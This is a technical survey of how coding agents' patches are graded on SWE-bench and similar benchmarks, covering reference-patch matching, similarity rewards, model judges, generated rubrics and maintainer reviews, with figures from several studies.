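In November 2025, the SWE-bench team measured how often submissions to its leaderboards contain the reference patch word for word. Its script removes comments, ignores files that the reference patch doesn't edit, then looks for every block of the reference patch in the candidate patch. The script allows extra changes elsewhere, so it would count Patch C as a match.

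| Benchmark | Average share of matches | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 6.7% (about 34 of 500) | 13% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 4% (12 of 300) | 11.2% |
| SWE-bench, all tasks | 2.45% (about 56 of 2,294) | 4.05% |

The average for Verified excludes one outlier. If patches had been graded by exact match, no ordinary submission would have scored above 13% on Verified, when the best scores from tests were around 75%. Weak tests explain only a small part of that gap, since most successful patches differ from the developer's.

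The team wanted to find submissions that reproduce known answers. It plans to run the script on every new submission and ask for an explanation if more than 20% of the patches match. The outlier, an agent called Honeycomb, had apparent match rates of 78.7% on Verified and 87.2% on Lite. Its file for Verified contained 2,236 patches instead of 500. Only 16 of the 500 that counted towards the score matched. The other 1,736 matched so often that they probably included the reference patches. The team attributed this to a mistake with the files, not to cheating.

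As a test for memorisation, this mostly catches wholesale copying. Two programmers can easily write the same one-line fix, so a few matches prove little. If a model remembers the developer's approach but renames a variable, its patch won't match. The test also misses a model that recalls a single condition or comment, as the models OpenAI questioned did, unless the rest of its patch is identical.

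### Text similarity as a training reward

Text similarity has had more success in training than in grading. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used it for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. Running tests would have been expensive, and most projects had no ready environment to run them in. Text similarity let the team draw on about 11 million merged pull requests, from which it selected bug fixes with a linked issue. The reward rule is short:

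```
reward = −1                                      if the answer has the wrong format
reward = matching ratio with the reference patch  otherwise
```

The model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, received the issue and the full text of the files the developer had changed, mixed with some related files that needed no change. It wrote 16 answers per issue. Training compared the rewards for these answers, so an answer became more likely only if it scored better than the others.

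Wei and colleagues compared the result with the original model and with a copy that learned by imitating written solutions based on the same pull requests. Each model got the right files for the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the tests then graded its patches:

| Model | Answers in the right format | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, one answer | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3, most common of 20 answers | 44.6% | 16.6% |
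| Trained by imitation | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Trained with the similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement over the original model comes from learning the answer format. The comparison with the model trained by imitation is more informative, because both trained models are about equally good at the format, yet the one trained with the similarity reward has a solve rate 5.2 points higher.

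In the full system, the model found the files itself, wrote 500 patches per task and chose one using tests it also wrote. It solved 41.0% of the tasks, the best result at the time for a model with under 100 billion parameters. With 20 patches per task it solved 33.6%, so part of the 41.0% came from the extra attempts and the tests that chose among them.

The team also tried exact match as the reward. The average reward was still close to zero at the end of training, because the model almost never reproduced a developer's patch exactly. If all 16 answers in a group get zero, the model learns nothing from comparing them. With the matching ratio, some answers nearly always score higher than others.

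That ranking can be wrong for a single task. Suppose a group consists of Patches A, B and C from the `page_number` task. Subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives:

| Patch | Reward | Reward relative to the group |
|---|---|---|
| A: valid alternative | 0.33 | −0.31 |
| B: partial fix | 0.22 | −1.04 |
| C: extra change | 0.58 | +1.35 |

Training on this group would discourage the clean solution and encourage the unwanted rewrite. But each group changes the model only slightly, and training went through 1,600 rounds of 32 issues each. If correct patches resemble the reference patch more than wrong ones do on average, scoring errors in different directions largely cancel out, and the model still improves. In a benchmark, averaging doesn't correct an individual verdict, so if Patch A is failed, the agent loses credit for the task.

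A similarity reward consistently favours the developer's structure and style, including any tidying up that the issue didn't require, so its errors don't cancel out. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this reward may keep the model from exploring other solutions that work equally well, and they planned to add code execution to later training.

Work since then has mostly moved towards scoring patches by tests or by predictions of test results. Arctic-SWE, for example, rewards an agent only if its patch passes the task's tests. According to *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026), SWE-RM trains a separate model to approximate test results without running anything, and R2E-Gym combines test runs with a model's judgment.

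### Judging behaviour without running the code

Ugare and Chandra at Meta asked whether a model could compare what two patches do by reading the code. They call two patches equivalent if they pass and fail the same task tests. The reference patch passes all of them, so a candidate patch is equivalent to it only if the benchmark would count the task as resolved.

The judge model is an agent that can search and read the repository for up to 100 steps, but it can't run the project's code or look at its history. In the stricter of two set-ups, it must also fill in a template: state what each patch changes, trace each test through both versions, give a counterexample if the results differ, and only then reach a verdict.

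The task django-13670 shows why the tracing helps. Django printed two-digit years incorrectly for years before 1000. One patch uses `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`, and another uses `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`. Both seem to turn the year 476 into "76", and without the template the judge called them equivalent. With the template, the judge looked up `format` and found that the file defines its own function of that name, which expects a date, not a number, so the first patch crashes.

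For the main comparison, Ugare and Chandra used 200 patches that an agent had written for SWE-bench Verified. The judge saw the candidate patch, the reference patch and the tests. Half of the candidate patches passed the tests, so a judge that guessed would be right half the time.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, with the patches and the issue | 80.0% | 86.0% |
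| One call, with the edited files as well | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Agent without the template | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Agent with the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Text similarity reached 73% accuracy when every patch with a *difflib* ratio above 0.4 was counted as correct. This figure is generous because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on these same 200 patches. Even so, text similarity was wrong about a quarter of the time, though better than chance, which gives a rough idea of the kind of signal that SWE-RL learned from.

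Access to the repository did not improve Opus's accuracy by itself, but adding the template did. The remaining mistakes had three main causes: the judge didn't trace the code fully, it guessed what an outside library does, or it noticed a real difference and dismissed it as unimportant. On 170 pairs of patches chosen to be harder, the template raised Opus's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, but Opus took nearly three times as many steps.

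An error rate of 7% is too high for ranking agents that are a point or two apart, though it is probably acceptable for training. The judge also inherits the tests' faults because it is meant to predict their results. The correct prediction for Patch A is that it fails, because T3 checks for a helper that doesn't exist. The method takes about 38 steps per patch, so it may well cost more than running the tests where a working environment exists.

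### Verdicts that allow for doubt

*Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (Kachroo, Hui and colleagues, 2026) describes FEAgent, a tool built at AWS that compares how two versions of a program behave beyond what the task tests check. It first maps both versions, including which functions call which and where values come from. A model then proposes inputs on which the two might behave differently. Two further model calls, each given only one version, predict what that version will do with a given input, so neither prediction can be adjusted to agree with the other. Fixed rules compare the predictions and return "equivalent", "inequivalent" or "unclear". The verdict is "unclear" if, for example, the predictions are unstable or some relevant code remains unchecked.

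When the two patches behave differently, FEAgent calls the candidate patch a possible regression if it loses or changes required behaviour of the reference patch, and a possible extension if it adds behaviour. For example, a version of `page_number` that returns page 1 for `None`, where the reference patch crashes, would be an extension. FEAgent doesn't decide whether an extension is desirable, because that depends on the issue or on a person's judgment.

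Kachroo and colleagues ran FEAgent on 331 patches that had passed all the tests on SWE-bench Verified. It flagged 109 as inequivalent to the reference patch. The team then ran each flagged patch and its reference patch on an input meant to show the difference. The difference appeared in 94 cases (86%) but not in 14, and one case was inconclusive. So at least 28.4% of the 331 patches behave differently from the reference patch, close to the 29.6% that PatchDiff found for other agents. The true share may be higher, since the team didn't run the same check on the 222 patches that FEAgent didn't flag.

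One of the 94 is a patch for django-11066. When Django renames a content type (a record that describes a kind of stored data), the reference patch clears the whole cache of these records. The candidate patch clears only the part for the default database. The function returns the same value under both patches, so a test of the return value alone wouldn't detect the difference. Whether the difference matters depends on whether a project uses several databases and what the issue requires for them.

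### Equivalent and correct

Matching the reference patch's behaviour is a stricter demand than being correct. Write c(x) for what the program does on input x with the candidate patch, r(x) for what it does with the reference patch, and S(x) for the set of results that the task allows:

```
c is correct                        if c(x) is in S(x) for every valid input x
c is equivalent to the reference    if c(x) = r(x)     for every valid input x
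```

If the reference patch is correct, every equivalent patch is correct too. But a correct patch is guaranteed to be equivalent only if the task allows a single result for every input, and few issues are that precise. For example, if both page 1 and page 7 are acceptable for "7.5", Patch E, which rounds decimals down, is correct but not equivalent to the reference.

If the reference patch has a fault, as in sympy-23262, an equivalent patch must have the same one.

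Comparing behaviour can still correct some of the other methods' mistakes. A perfect comparison of how `page_number` behaves on text would accept Patch A, which fails one of the task tests and scores only 0.33 for similarity. Kachroo and colleagues suggest using FEAgent to find correct patches that strict tests have rejected, but they tried it only on patches that had passed.

They state that a confirmed difference does not by itself establish that a flagged patch fails to do what the issue asks, and they did not judge how many of the 94 are wrong. In the PatchDiff sample, inspectors called 22 of 77 differing patches certainly incorrect. If the 94 split the same way, about 27 would be wrong, or 8% of all 331, and most of the other 67 would be uncertain.

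Wu and colleagues point out that a patch can be compared with the developer's fix only once that fix exists. An open issue has no reference patch yet, so a maintainer deciding whether to merge an agent's fix needs another standard, such as written requirements, tests based on them or another maintainer's review.

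## Rubrics that a model writes from the repository

A person or a model can use a rubric to grade a patch without running it or having the developer's fix. Writing a rubric by hand for every task is slow, and several teams now have a model do it. Like a strict test, a generated criterion may describe one way of doing the task instead of the task itself.

### How Agentic Rubrics works

The method that later work builds on comes from Scale AI, the maker of SWE-bench Pro. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, give an agent the issue and a copy of the repository from before the merge. The agent can search the code and read the existing tests, but it has no access to the reference patch, the task tests or the project's history. Within 30 turns it must write a file of criteria on four axes:

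- File change (4 to 8 criteria): the patch edits the right places and little else.
- Match to the description (3 to 6): the patch does what the issue asks.
- Integrity (3 to 6): the patch doesn't weaken tests, rename things wholesale or add needless dependencies.
- Runtime (3 to 6): as far as a reader can tell from the text, the code will behave as intended when it runs.

Each criterion has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). A judge model then reads the issue, the patch and the rubric, and marks each criterion as met or unmet. It can't open the repository or run anything. The score is the weighted share of criteria met:

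```
score = Σ (wᵢ × sᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

wᵢ = weight of criterion i (1, 2 or 3)
sᵢ = 1 if the patch meets criterion i, otherwise 0
```

Exploring the repository makes the criteria more concrete. In a task about how keyboard shortcuts appear in HTML, a model that saw only the issue wrote a criterion that required changes to the file with the "HTML generation logic". The agent that had searched the code wrote one that required changes to the class `KeyboardTransform` in `transforms.py`. A judge can check the second criterion more reliably, but a patch that fixes the problem in another class will fail it.

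### A rubric for the `page_number` task

Here is a short rubric for the `page_number` task, with the marks that a careful judge would give the three candidate patches.

| Criterion | Weight | A: valid alternative | B: partial fix | C: extra change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text gives page 1 | 3 | met | met | met |
| Other non-numeric text gives page 1 | 3 | met | unmet | met |
| Valid numbers work as before | 2 | met | met | met |
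| Nothing unrelated changes | 2 | met | met | unmet |
| Score | | 10/10 = 1.0 | 7/10 = 0.7 | 8/10 = 0.8 |

Patch A comes first, but both the task tests and diff similarity favoured Patch C. Patch B gets 0.7 even though the page still crashes on "x", because a must-have criterion only carries more weight than the others, and failing it doesn't disqualify the patch.

Now suppose the agent adds a needless criterion, "uses a helper", with a weight of 2, because the project often uses small helper functions. Patch A, the clean solution, drops to 10/12, or 0.83, and Patch C rises to the same score. With a weight of 3, Patch C would score 0.85 and Patch A 0.77.

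### Choosing among 16 patches

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the method as a way to pick the best of several attempts. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, attempted each SWE-bench Verified task 16 times. Each selection method then chose one patch per task, and the task counted as resolved if that patch passed its tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics, and GPT-5 marked the patches against them.

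| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Self-consistency: the patch most like the other 15 | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests that Claude wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch that Claude wrote | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Patch classifier: GPT-5's opinion of each patch, without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

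Rubrics recovered 63% of the gap between random and perfect choice for the first model and 56% for the second, which is 3.5 and 4.0 points more than the patch classifier. Each percentage has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance could explain part of these leads, though rubrics scored highest for both models. Rubrics cost about $0.25 per task to produce, compared with $0.50 for the tests and $0.64 for the model-written patch.

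Rubrics written without access to the repository did 4.0 points worse for Qwen3-32B, slightly below the classifier, and 1.4 points worse for Qwen3-Coder. Much of the benefit for Qwen3-32B therefore came from reading the code.

A rubric can have some flaws and still work for choosing a patch. If all 16 candidates fail a needless criterion, they lose the same number of points and the choice doesn't change. The criterion does harm when some good patches meet it and others don't, or when someone reads the score as a measure of how much of the task is done.

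To find out how often this happens, Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the task tests but scored below 0.7. On a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-5 classed 54% of the objections based on the rubric as useful and 46% as unhelpful. The useful ones mostly concerned a missed cause or an unhandled case, while many of the unhelpful ones required a particular implementation. GPT-5 had also scored the patches, so this is not an independent check, but it still rejected nearly half of the objections.

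Both kinds occur in the rubric for matplotlib-26291. In that issue, saving a figure with tight margins causes a crash if the figure has a small chart drawn inside a larger one, because an object needed for drawing is missing. One patch returns a box of zero size whenever that object is missing. This stops the crash and the tests pass, but the layout ignores the small chart. The rubric requires the small chart to keep its position and size, which the tests did not check. But it also requires the fix to set `self.figure` before one particular function call, and a good patch could work differently.

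### Validation on 7,291 patches

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, use the same kind of rubric to score patches instead of choosing among them. They work at Faros AI, which has a commercial interest in the result because its product Time Machine uses this score to compare coding agents by replaying a customer's past work, according to the company's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*. The team has published its rubrics and the judge's verdicts, so others can check the numbers, and the paper includes several unflattering results.

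The team changed the method in a few ways. The prompt tells the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that any correct implementation must be able to meet every criterion, and it limits criteria about added tests or documentation to a weight of 1. The agent never sees the reference patch, but the length of that patch determines roughly how many criteria it should write:

```
N = min(60, round(8 + L/12))

L = number of changed lines in the reference patch
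```

The seven-line patch for `page_number` would give nine criteria. The judge, GPT-5.4, marks the whole rubric in one call that doesn't include the weights. A rubric costs about $0.25 and each judgment about half a cent.

Gerek and colleagues scored the public patches of fifteen systems on SWE-bench Verified and compared the scores with the test results for 7,291 patches. Their main measure is AUROC, the chance that a random resolved patch scores higher than a random unresolved one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. They computed AUROC separately for each of the 400 tasks that had both kinds of patch, and it averaged 0.826. The ordering was perfect on 27% of these tasks and no better than chance on 9%.

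Resolved patches averaged 0.836 and unresolved ones 0.513, but about 18% of the unresolved patches scored at least as high as the average resolved patch. No cut-off score would therefore reliably separate the two groups.

The axes differ in how well they separate the two groups, and in how the reference patches do on them:

| Axis | AUROC | Average score of the reference patches |
|---|---|---|
| File change | 0.773 | 0.750 |
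| Match to the description | 0.766 | 0.819 |
| Runtime | 0.760 | 0.834 |
| Integrity | 0.583 | 0.883 |
| All criteria | 0.826 | 0.814 |

The integrity criteria barely help separate the groups, because a patch can leave the tests and dependencies alone without fixing anything. The file-change criteria separate the groups about as well as any, but the developers' own patches fail them more often than any other criteria.

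A score of 0.814 is low for patches that the benchmark treats as the right answers. Only 59 of the 500 reference patches met every criterion, and 47 scored below 0.5. When a reference patch fails a criterion, the criterion may be unnecessary, the patch may have a real gap, or the judge may be wrong, and the averages don't separate these causes. But it is hard to believe that merged fixes typically leave a fifth of the work undone, so a score of 0.8 probably doesn't mean that an agent's patch does either.

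### Patches that differ from the reference

A rubric should treat valid alternatives as fairly as near copies of the developer's fix. To test this, Gerek and colleagues replaced the names, numbers and strings in each patch's added lines with placeholders and collected every sequence of three consecutive tokens. They classed a resolved patch as different if it contained fewer than half of the reference patch's sequences. By this measure, 38% of resolved patches were different.

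| Resolved patches | Average score | AUROC against unresolved patches |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the reference | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Different from the reference | 0.777 | 0.763 |

The rubrics rank most passing patches that differ from the developer's above the failures, so they do much more than recognise the developer's code. But these patches score about 0.1 lower on average, roughly the weight of one important criterion in a ten-item rubric. The gap is widest on the file-change axis. Some of the gap may be deserved, because wrong patches that passed weak tests are probably more common among the different ones, but the rest is the "uses a helper" problem on a larger scale.

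Another weakness is that the score depends heavily on which rubric the agent writes. For 100 tasks, the team generated three rubrics each and had the judge mark four patches five times against every rubric. Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated judgments (standard deviations of 0.081 and 0.020). In a larger comparison, a patch's score changed by 0.11 on average when the agent wrote a new rubric. Two patches are therefore comparable only if the judge uses the same rubric for both, and even then another rubric might reverse their order.

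The noise mostly cancels out over many tasks. Average AUROC stayed between 0.818 and 0.842 across the three sets of rubrics. Averaging the scores from four rubrics per task should halve the random error for about a dollar, but it would not remove a bias that all four share.

### What agreement with flawed tests can prove

The labels behind these AUROC figures come from the task tests, which make mistakes of their own. Suppose ten agents attempt a task and six of their patches are correct, but a strict test rejects two of the six. The benchmark then lists four patches as resolved and six as unresolved. A perfect grader, which gives 1 to every correct patch and 0 to every wrong one, would get:

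```
pairs of one resolved and one unresolved patch         4 × 6 = 24
resolved patch scores higher (against 4 wrong ones)    4 × 4 = 16
tie (against 2 correct but rejected ones)              4 × 2 = 8

AUROC = (16 + 8/2) / 24 = 0.83
```

A grader that repeated the strict test's mistake would score 1, so an average of 0.826 doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from the rubrics and how much from the tests. The scores do contain information about whether patches work, since the tests are right more often than not and random marks would give 0.5. But the average can't show that the rubric is right in any particular case where it disagrees with the tests.

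AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score would turn Patch B's 0.7 into 0.49 and leave AUROC unchanged, so the validation can't support reading 0.7 as "70% done". Gerek and colleagues list the size of the scores among the things they have not established.

The rubrics' agreement with the tests may also come from memorization or prompt tuning. Both models finished training long after the tasks became public, and the team can't rule out that the agent remembered reference patches and wrote their details into the criteria. The team also used an automated search to improve the agent's prompt, with test verdicts as the target. The search included 85 of the 500 tasks. On tasks outside the search, AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.838, so the prompt isn't fitted to particular tasks, though it may still reflect general patterns in the tests.

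### Four disagreements

The averages can't show who is right, so Gerek and colleagues examined individual cases. They chose these to illustrate different causes, so the cases don't show how common each cause is.

In **django-16667**, a Django date form crashes if someone enters an enormous year. The code already handled other invalid dates by returning the user's input as text, and thirteen of the fifteen systems extended this to enormous years. The developer's patch instead returns the constant string "0-0-0", which the test requires even though that string doesn't appear in the issue. None of the thirteen patches passed the tests, but nine scored 1.0 on the rubric.

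The rubric is right to accept these patches, but it has the opposite bias. Two of its criteria, worth 5 of the 22 points, require the existing fallback text, so the developer's patch scores only 0.773. The issue doesn't ask for either the existing text or the developer's behaviour. Because no system resolved the task, it has no pairs to compare and doesn't count towards the average AUROC. The same is true of 64 other tasks, which probably have many of the benchmark's strictest tests.

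**django-14122.** Django can give a type of record a default sort order. When a query grouped records, Django also grouped them by the fields in that sort order, and the issue is a request to stop this. A patch from the agent Gru stops this, but it also wrongly makes Django ignore sort fields that the programmer explicitly requested for the query. The task tests don't check explicit sorting, so the patch passed.

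One criterion requires explicit sorting to keep its effect on grouping, and the judge correctly marked it unmet. This failure is a real regression that the tests missed, but the criterion is worth only 3 of the 24 points, so most of the patch's low score of 0.083 has other causes. Two other criteria, worth 6 points, require the developer's own mechanism, including a specific variable name. Three more, worth 7 points, describe behaviour that the patch arguably does provide. Dropping the two criteria that require the developer's mechanism and crediting these three would raise the score to 9/18, or 0.5.

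Resolving astropy-8707 requires making two functions in Astropy, an astronomy library, accept raw bytes as well as text. Gru's patch does this but leaves a stray line, `**kwargs):`, in another file. Python can't load that file, so the tests fail immediately. The patch still scored 0.943 on the rubric. The stray line was visible in the diff, but no criterion covered whether the code was valid Python. A syntax check would have caught the error in well under a second, without a working installation of the project, so there is little reason not to run one before the judge.

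In django-10914, the task is to set a new default for uploaded file permissions, and the developer did this by changing one line of the settings. Twelve systems made the same change, and four of them changed nothing else. Three of those four patches scored 0.762, and the fourth scored 0.238.

The difference comes from four criteria, worth 11 of the 21 points, that all depend on the effect of that one line. The judge marked all four met for five of the twelve patches and all four unmet for the other seven. It is usually more consistent, and when the team had it mark 400 patches five times each, its verdicts on a criterion differed only 4.8% of the time. But when several criteria depend on one fact, one mistake about that fact can remove half the points.

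Faros AI's July 2026 post gives a rough breakdown of why tests and rubric scores disagree on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The company took 152 patches that had failed the benchmark's tests but scored higher than the average passing patch, and had a model sort them by cause. The model classed 47% as near misses, 23% as valid solutions with a different design, and 7% as working changes that broke something else. It attributed about a fifth to the judge's mistakes, such as crediting placeholder code, and 1% to faulty rubrics.

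Faros AI concludes that the score worked as intended in about three quarters of these cases. That figure is generous because it includes the near misses, and the post gives a broken import as an example of both a near miss and a mistake by the judge. A patch with a broken import usually doesn't run. Only the 23%, or about 35 patches, supports the rubric over the tests, and that figure relies on a model's opinion in a post that promotes the company's product.

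### How often judge models misread a criterion

Human labels for single criteria can separate a bad criterion from a bad verdict, which test results can't do. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,458 such labels, 843 of them for coding agents. Two groups labelled everything independently, and the team resolved disagreements by going back to the evidence.

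GPT-5.4, the judge that Gerek and colleagues use, did best of 18 models on the coding part. Its accuracy, averaged over met and unmet criteria, was 89.4%, while the human labellers averaged 90.5% against the final labels. If each mark had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all ten marks on a ten-criterion rubric would be right only about a third of the time.

The best judges make different mistakes. GPT-5.4 tends to be strict on coding tasks and often treats an optional condition as a requirement. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 are more lenient and sometimes overlook a missing step. On average, any two of these models shared only about a fifth of their errors. Combining judges from different companies might therefore help more than asking one judge repeatedly. Peng and colleagues found that repeated votes stop helping after three to five, since they can't correct an error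 that the model makes every time.

Marking several criteria in one call is also risky. All six models in that experiment became less accurate when they marked four or five coding criteria per call, often by more than ten points. Raghavendra and Gerek both have the judge mark the whole rubric at once. The loss is probably smaller for patches, because their judges read only a short diff, while Peng's had to search records of an agent's entire session, averaging 49,000 tokens.

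### Rubrics drafted from the reference patch

Some teams show the model the developer's fix before it writes the rubric. This helps the model identify the cause of the bug, but also makes it more likely to write criteria tied to that fix. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, had people revise the drafts to address this. They worked at Google on bugs that automatic checking tools had found in Google's own code.

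Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric from each bug report and its reference patch. Each draft gave the cause of the bug, the requirements for a valid fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. One developer then edited the draft, and a second checked the edits. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting text. In 31 drafts they removed unnecessary requirements, such as a rule that changes must be minimal, and in 10 they loosened requirements that only a copy of the reference patch could meet. Nine drafts contained factual errors, including wrong diagnoses, even though the model had been given the reference patch.

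The team then tested the judge, also Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 115 patches that had passed the test for their bug. Three people had agreed that 44 of these were valid and 71 were not. The last column is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two error rates were calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

| What the judge used | Valid patches rejected | Invalid patches accepted | Kappa |
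|---|---|---|---|
| Revised rubric | 7% | 31% | 0.57 |
| Draft rubric | 34% | 27% | 0.38 |
| Draft rubric without a fixed template | 18% | 49% | 0.29 |
| Reference patch, no rubric | 16% | 41% | 0.39 |

The judge rejected twice as many valid patches with the draft rubric as with the reference patch alone. A judge that sees only the patch can still accept a different fix as equally good, but when the draft rubric turns the patch's details into requirements, the judge enforces them. Human revision of the rubric corrected most of this over-rejection, but the judge accepted slightly more invalid patches.

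The comparison favours the revised rubrics, because the three people used them to label the patches. A patch can also count as "invalid" even if it fixes the bug. The judge often rejected patches that fixed it in a way the rubric disallowed, and one example rubric in the paper requires the developer to set a variable's starting value in one particular place. Such rules may be reasonable inside one company, but a benchmark that enforced them without stating them in the task would have the same problem as strict tests.

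A judge that compares patches directly can do well when the question is narrower. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a study of Linux kernel crashes, reports about 90% agreement between its judge model and earlier manual comparisons of agents' and developers' patches for 79 bugs.

Another option is to use the same general rubric for every task and show the judge the reference patch as background. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang et al., 2026) does this for 353 tasks in which an agent must repair security holes. Its tasks and reference patches come from models, not from merged pull requests. The judge uses the rubric to check whether a patch removes the cause of the hole, covers all the affected code and preserves the program's normal behaviour. A shared rubric can't contain details of one solution, but the judge may still favour a patch that resembles the reference.

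Two separate calls to GPT-5.6 Luna rate each patch from 0 to 100, and a security expert reviews the patch if the ratings differ by more than 20 points. That happened for 41 of the 353 patches, and the experts judged 29 of the 41 incomplete. For the other 88.4% of patches, the ratings were within 20 points of each other, but this agreement mainly measures consistency, because two calls to one model can easily make the same mistake. In a separate count, experts found 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete. Luo and colleagues use the ratings only as a supplement and base their published scores on tests.

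None of these teams compared rubrics written with and without the reference patch on the same candidates. Gerek and colleagues found lower scores for patches unlike the reference, so hiding the patch doesn't remove the bias towards it. They didn't test whether human revision would help. An agent that doesn't need to see the patch can, however, write the rubric for an open issue before anyone has fixed it. Gerek and colleagues' formula for the number of criteria would then need replacing, because it uses the length of the reference patch, which wouldn't exist yet.

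## Maintainers as graders and as authors of rubrics

On a real project, a patch succeeds when a maintainer merges it. A maintainer can accept a fix that looks nothing like the developer's, or reject code that passes every test but would be hard to maintain. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked maintainers to review agents' patches. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, had maintainers write their standards as rubrics. A third group turned old review comments into tests.

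### METR's review of 296 patches

For its March 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. The three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. These tasks are small, with reference patches that change about 17 lines on average.

The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR removed leftover debugging files and put the patches on GitHub in private copies of the old repositories. It didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, and it never sent them two fixes for the same issue in one batch.

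The maintainers reviewed as they normally would, with two exceptions. They ignored missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. They also didn't have the project's automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. For each patch, they either accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how far it had progressed towards being mergeable.

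Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 reference patches, a random half of those for the sample. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR took this as the best result a good patch could expect and divided each model's merge rate by it:

```
corrected merge rate = share of a model's patches that maintainers would merge / 0.68
```

A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets a corrected rate of 50%. On average, the corrected rates were 24.2 percentage points below the models' test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that maintainers would merge roughly 40% of the patches that passed the tests, or a little under 60% after the correction. METR's summary is that about half of the passing patches would not be merged.

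### How far to trust the correction

The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 81%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. With the same 40% acceptance, the corrected share of mergeable patches would be between about 49% and 73%.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that reviewers err in one direction, by refusing good patches. Suppose they accept a good patch with probability a and a bad one with probability b. If a share g of the passing patches is good, then

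```
share accepted = g × a + (1 − g) × b
g = (share accepted − b) / (a − b)
```

| Bad patches accepted by mistake (b) | Passing patches that are good (g), with 40% accepted and a = 0.68 |
|---|---|
| 0% (METR's assumption) | 59% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 20% | 42% |

The correction is therefore generous to the agents if maintainers sometimes let a bad patch through, as they surely do.

METR also assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests, which works against the agents. It checked this by having maintainers review the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. Adjusting for that case hardly changed the results. But with only 27 issues, the true share of issues with a wrongly rejected patch could be as high as 19%, and OpenAI's February 2026 audit found serious flaws in at least 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

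### Why maintainers refused passing patches

METR sorted the rejections by main reason. Some patches did not fix the problem or had bugs, and others fixed it but broke something else. These are false acceptances like those PatchDiff and *SWE-ABS* looked for, but here a person who knows the project judged the patches. Other patches worked but had poor code quality, which the tests were not meant to check. For instance, some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

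The mix of failures changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without completing the task. With Claude Opus 4, the merge rate barely rose, though many failures shifted from broken code to code that was only poor in quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was clearly behind the Anthropic models on quality, despite a similar test score.

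METR also asked whether the gap between tests and maintainers is growing. It fitted a straight line through the five models' results by release date:

| Patches compared | Average gap (points) | Growth of the gap per year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All, corrected | 24.2 | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All, uncorrected | 34.9 | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that were the best at release, corrected | 20.6 | 4.1 (12.1) |
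| scikit-learn only, corrected | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, corrected | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |

The gap appears in every row. How much it grows depends on which models and projects are included, and for scikit-learn it shrinks. METR calls the trend weak evidence, which seems right for a line fitted to five points.

METR interprets the gap cautiously because the agents had one attempt and could not respond to a review, whereas human contributors usually make the changes a reviewer requests and resubmit. Better prompts might also fix many of the quality problems. The study covers only one agent set-up and nothing newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap for late-2026 models is unknown. For the models in the study, it is well established that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified did not mean an agent could close 60% of a project's issues unaided.

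### The same change, refused on a second reading

Maintainers of the same projects turned down about 15 of the 47 human patches, even though each was a reference patch.

Most of the objections were probably minor. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the patches as at least 80% of the way there. Some objections may have arisen because a project's standards had risen since the original merge, or because a reviewer missed the automatic checks. Others may have concerned real faults that the first reviewer overlooked. A few maintainers may also have recognised an old change, which would have made them more likely to accept it.

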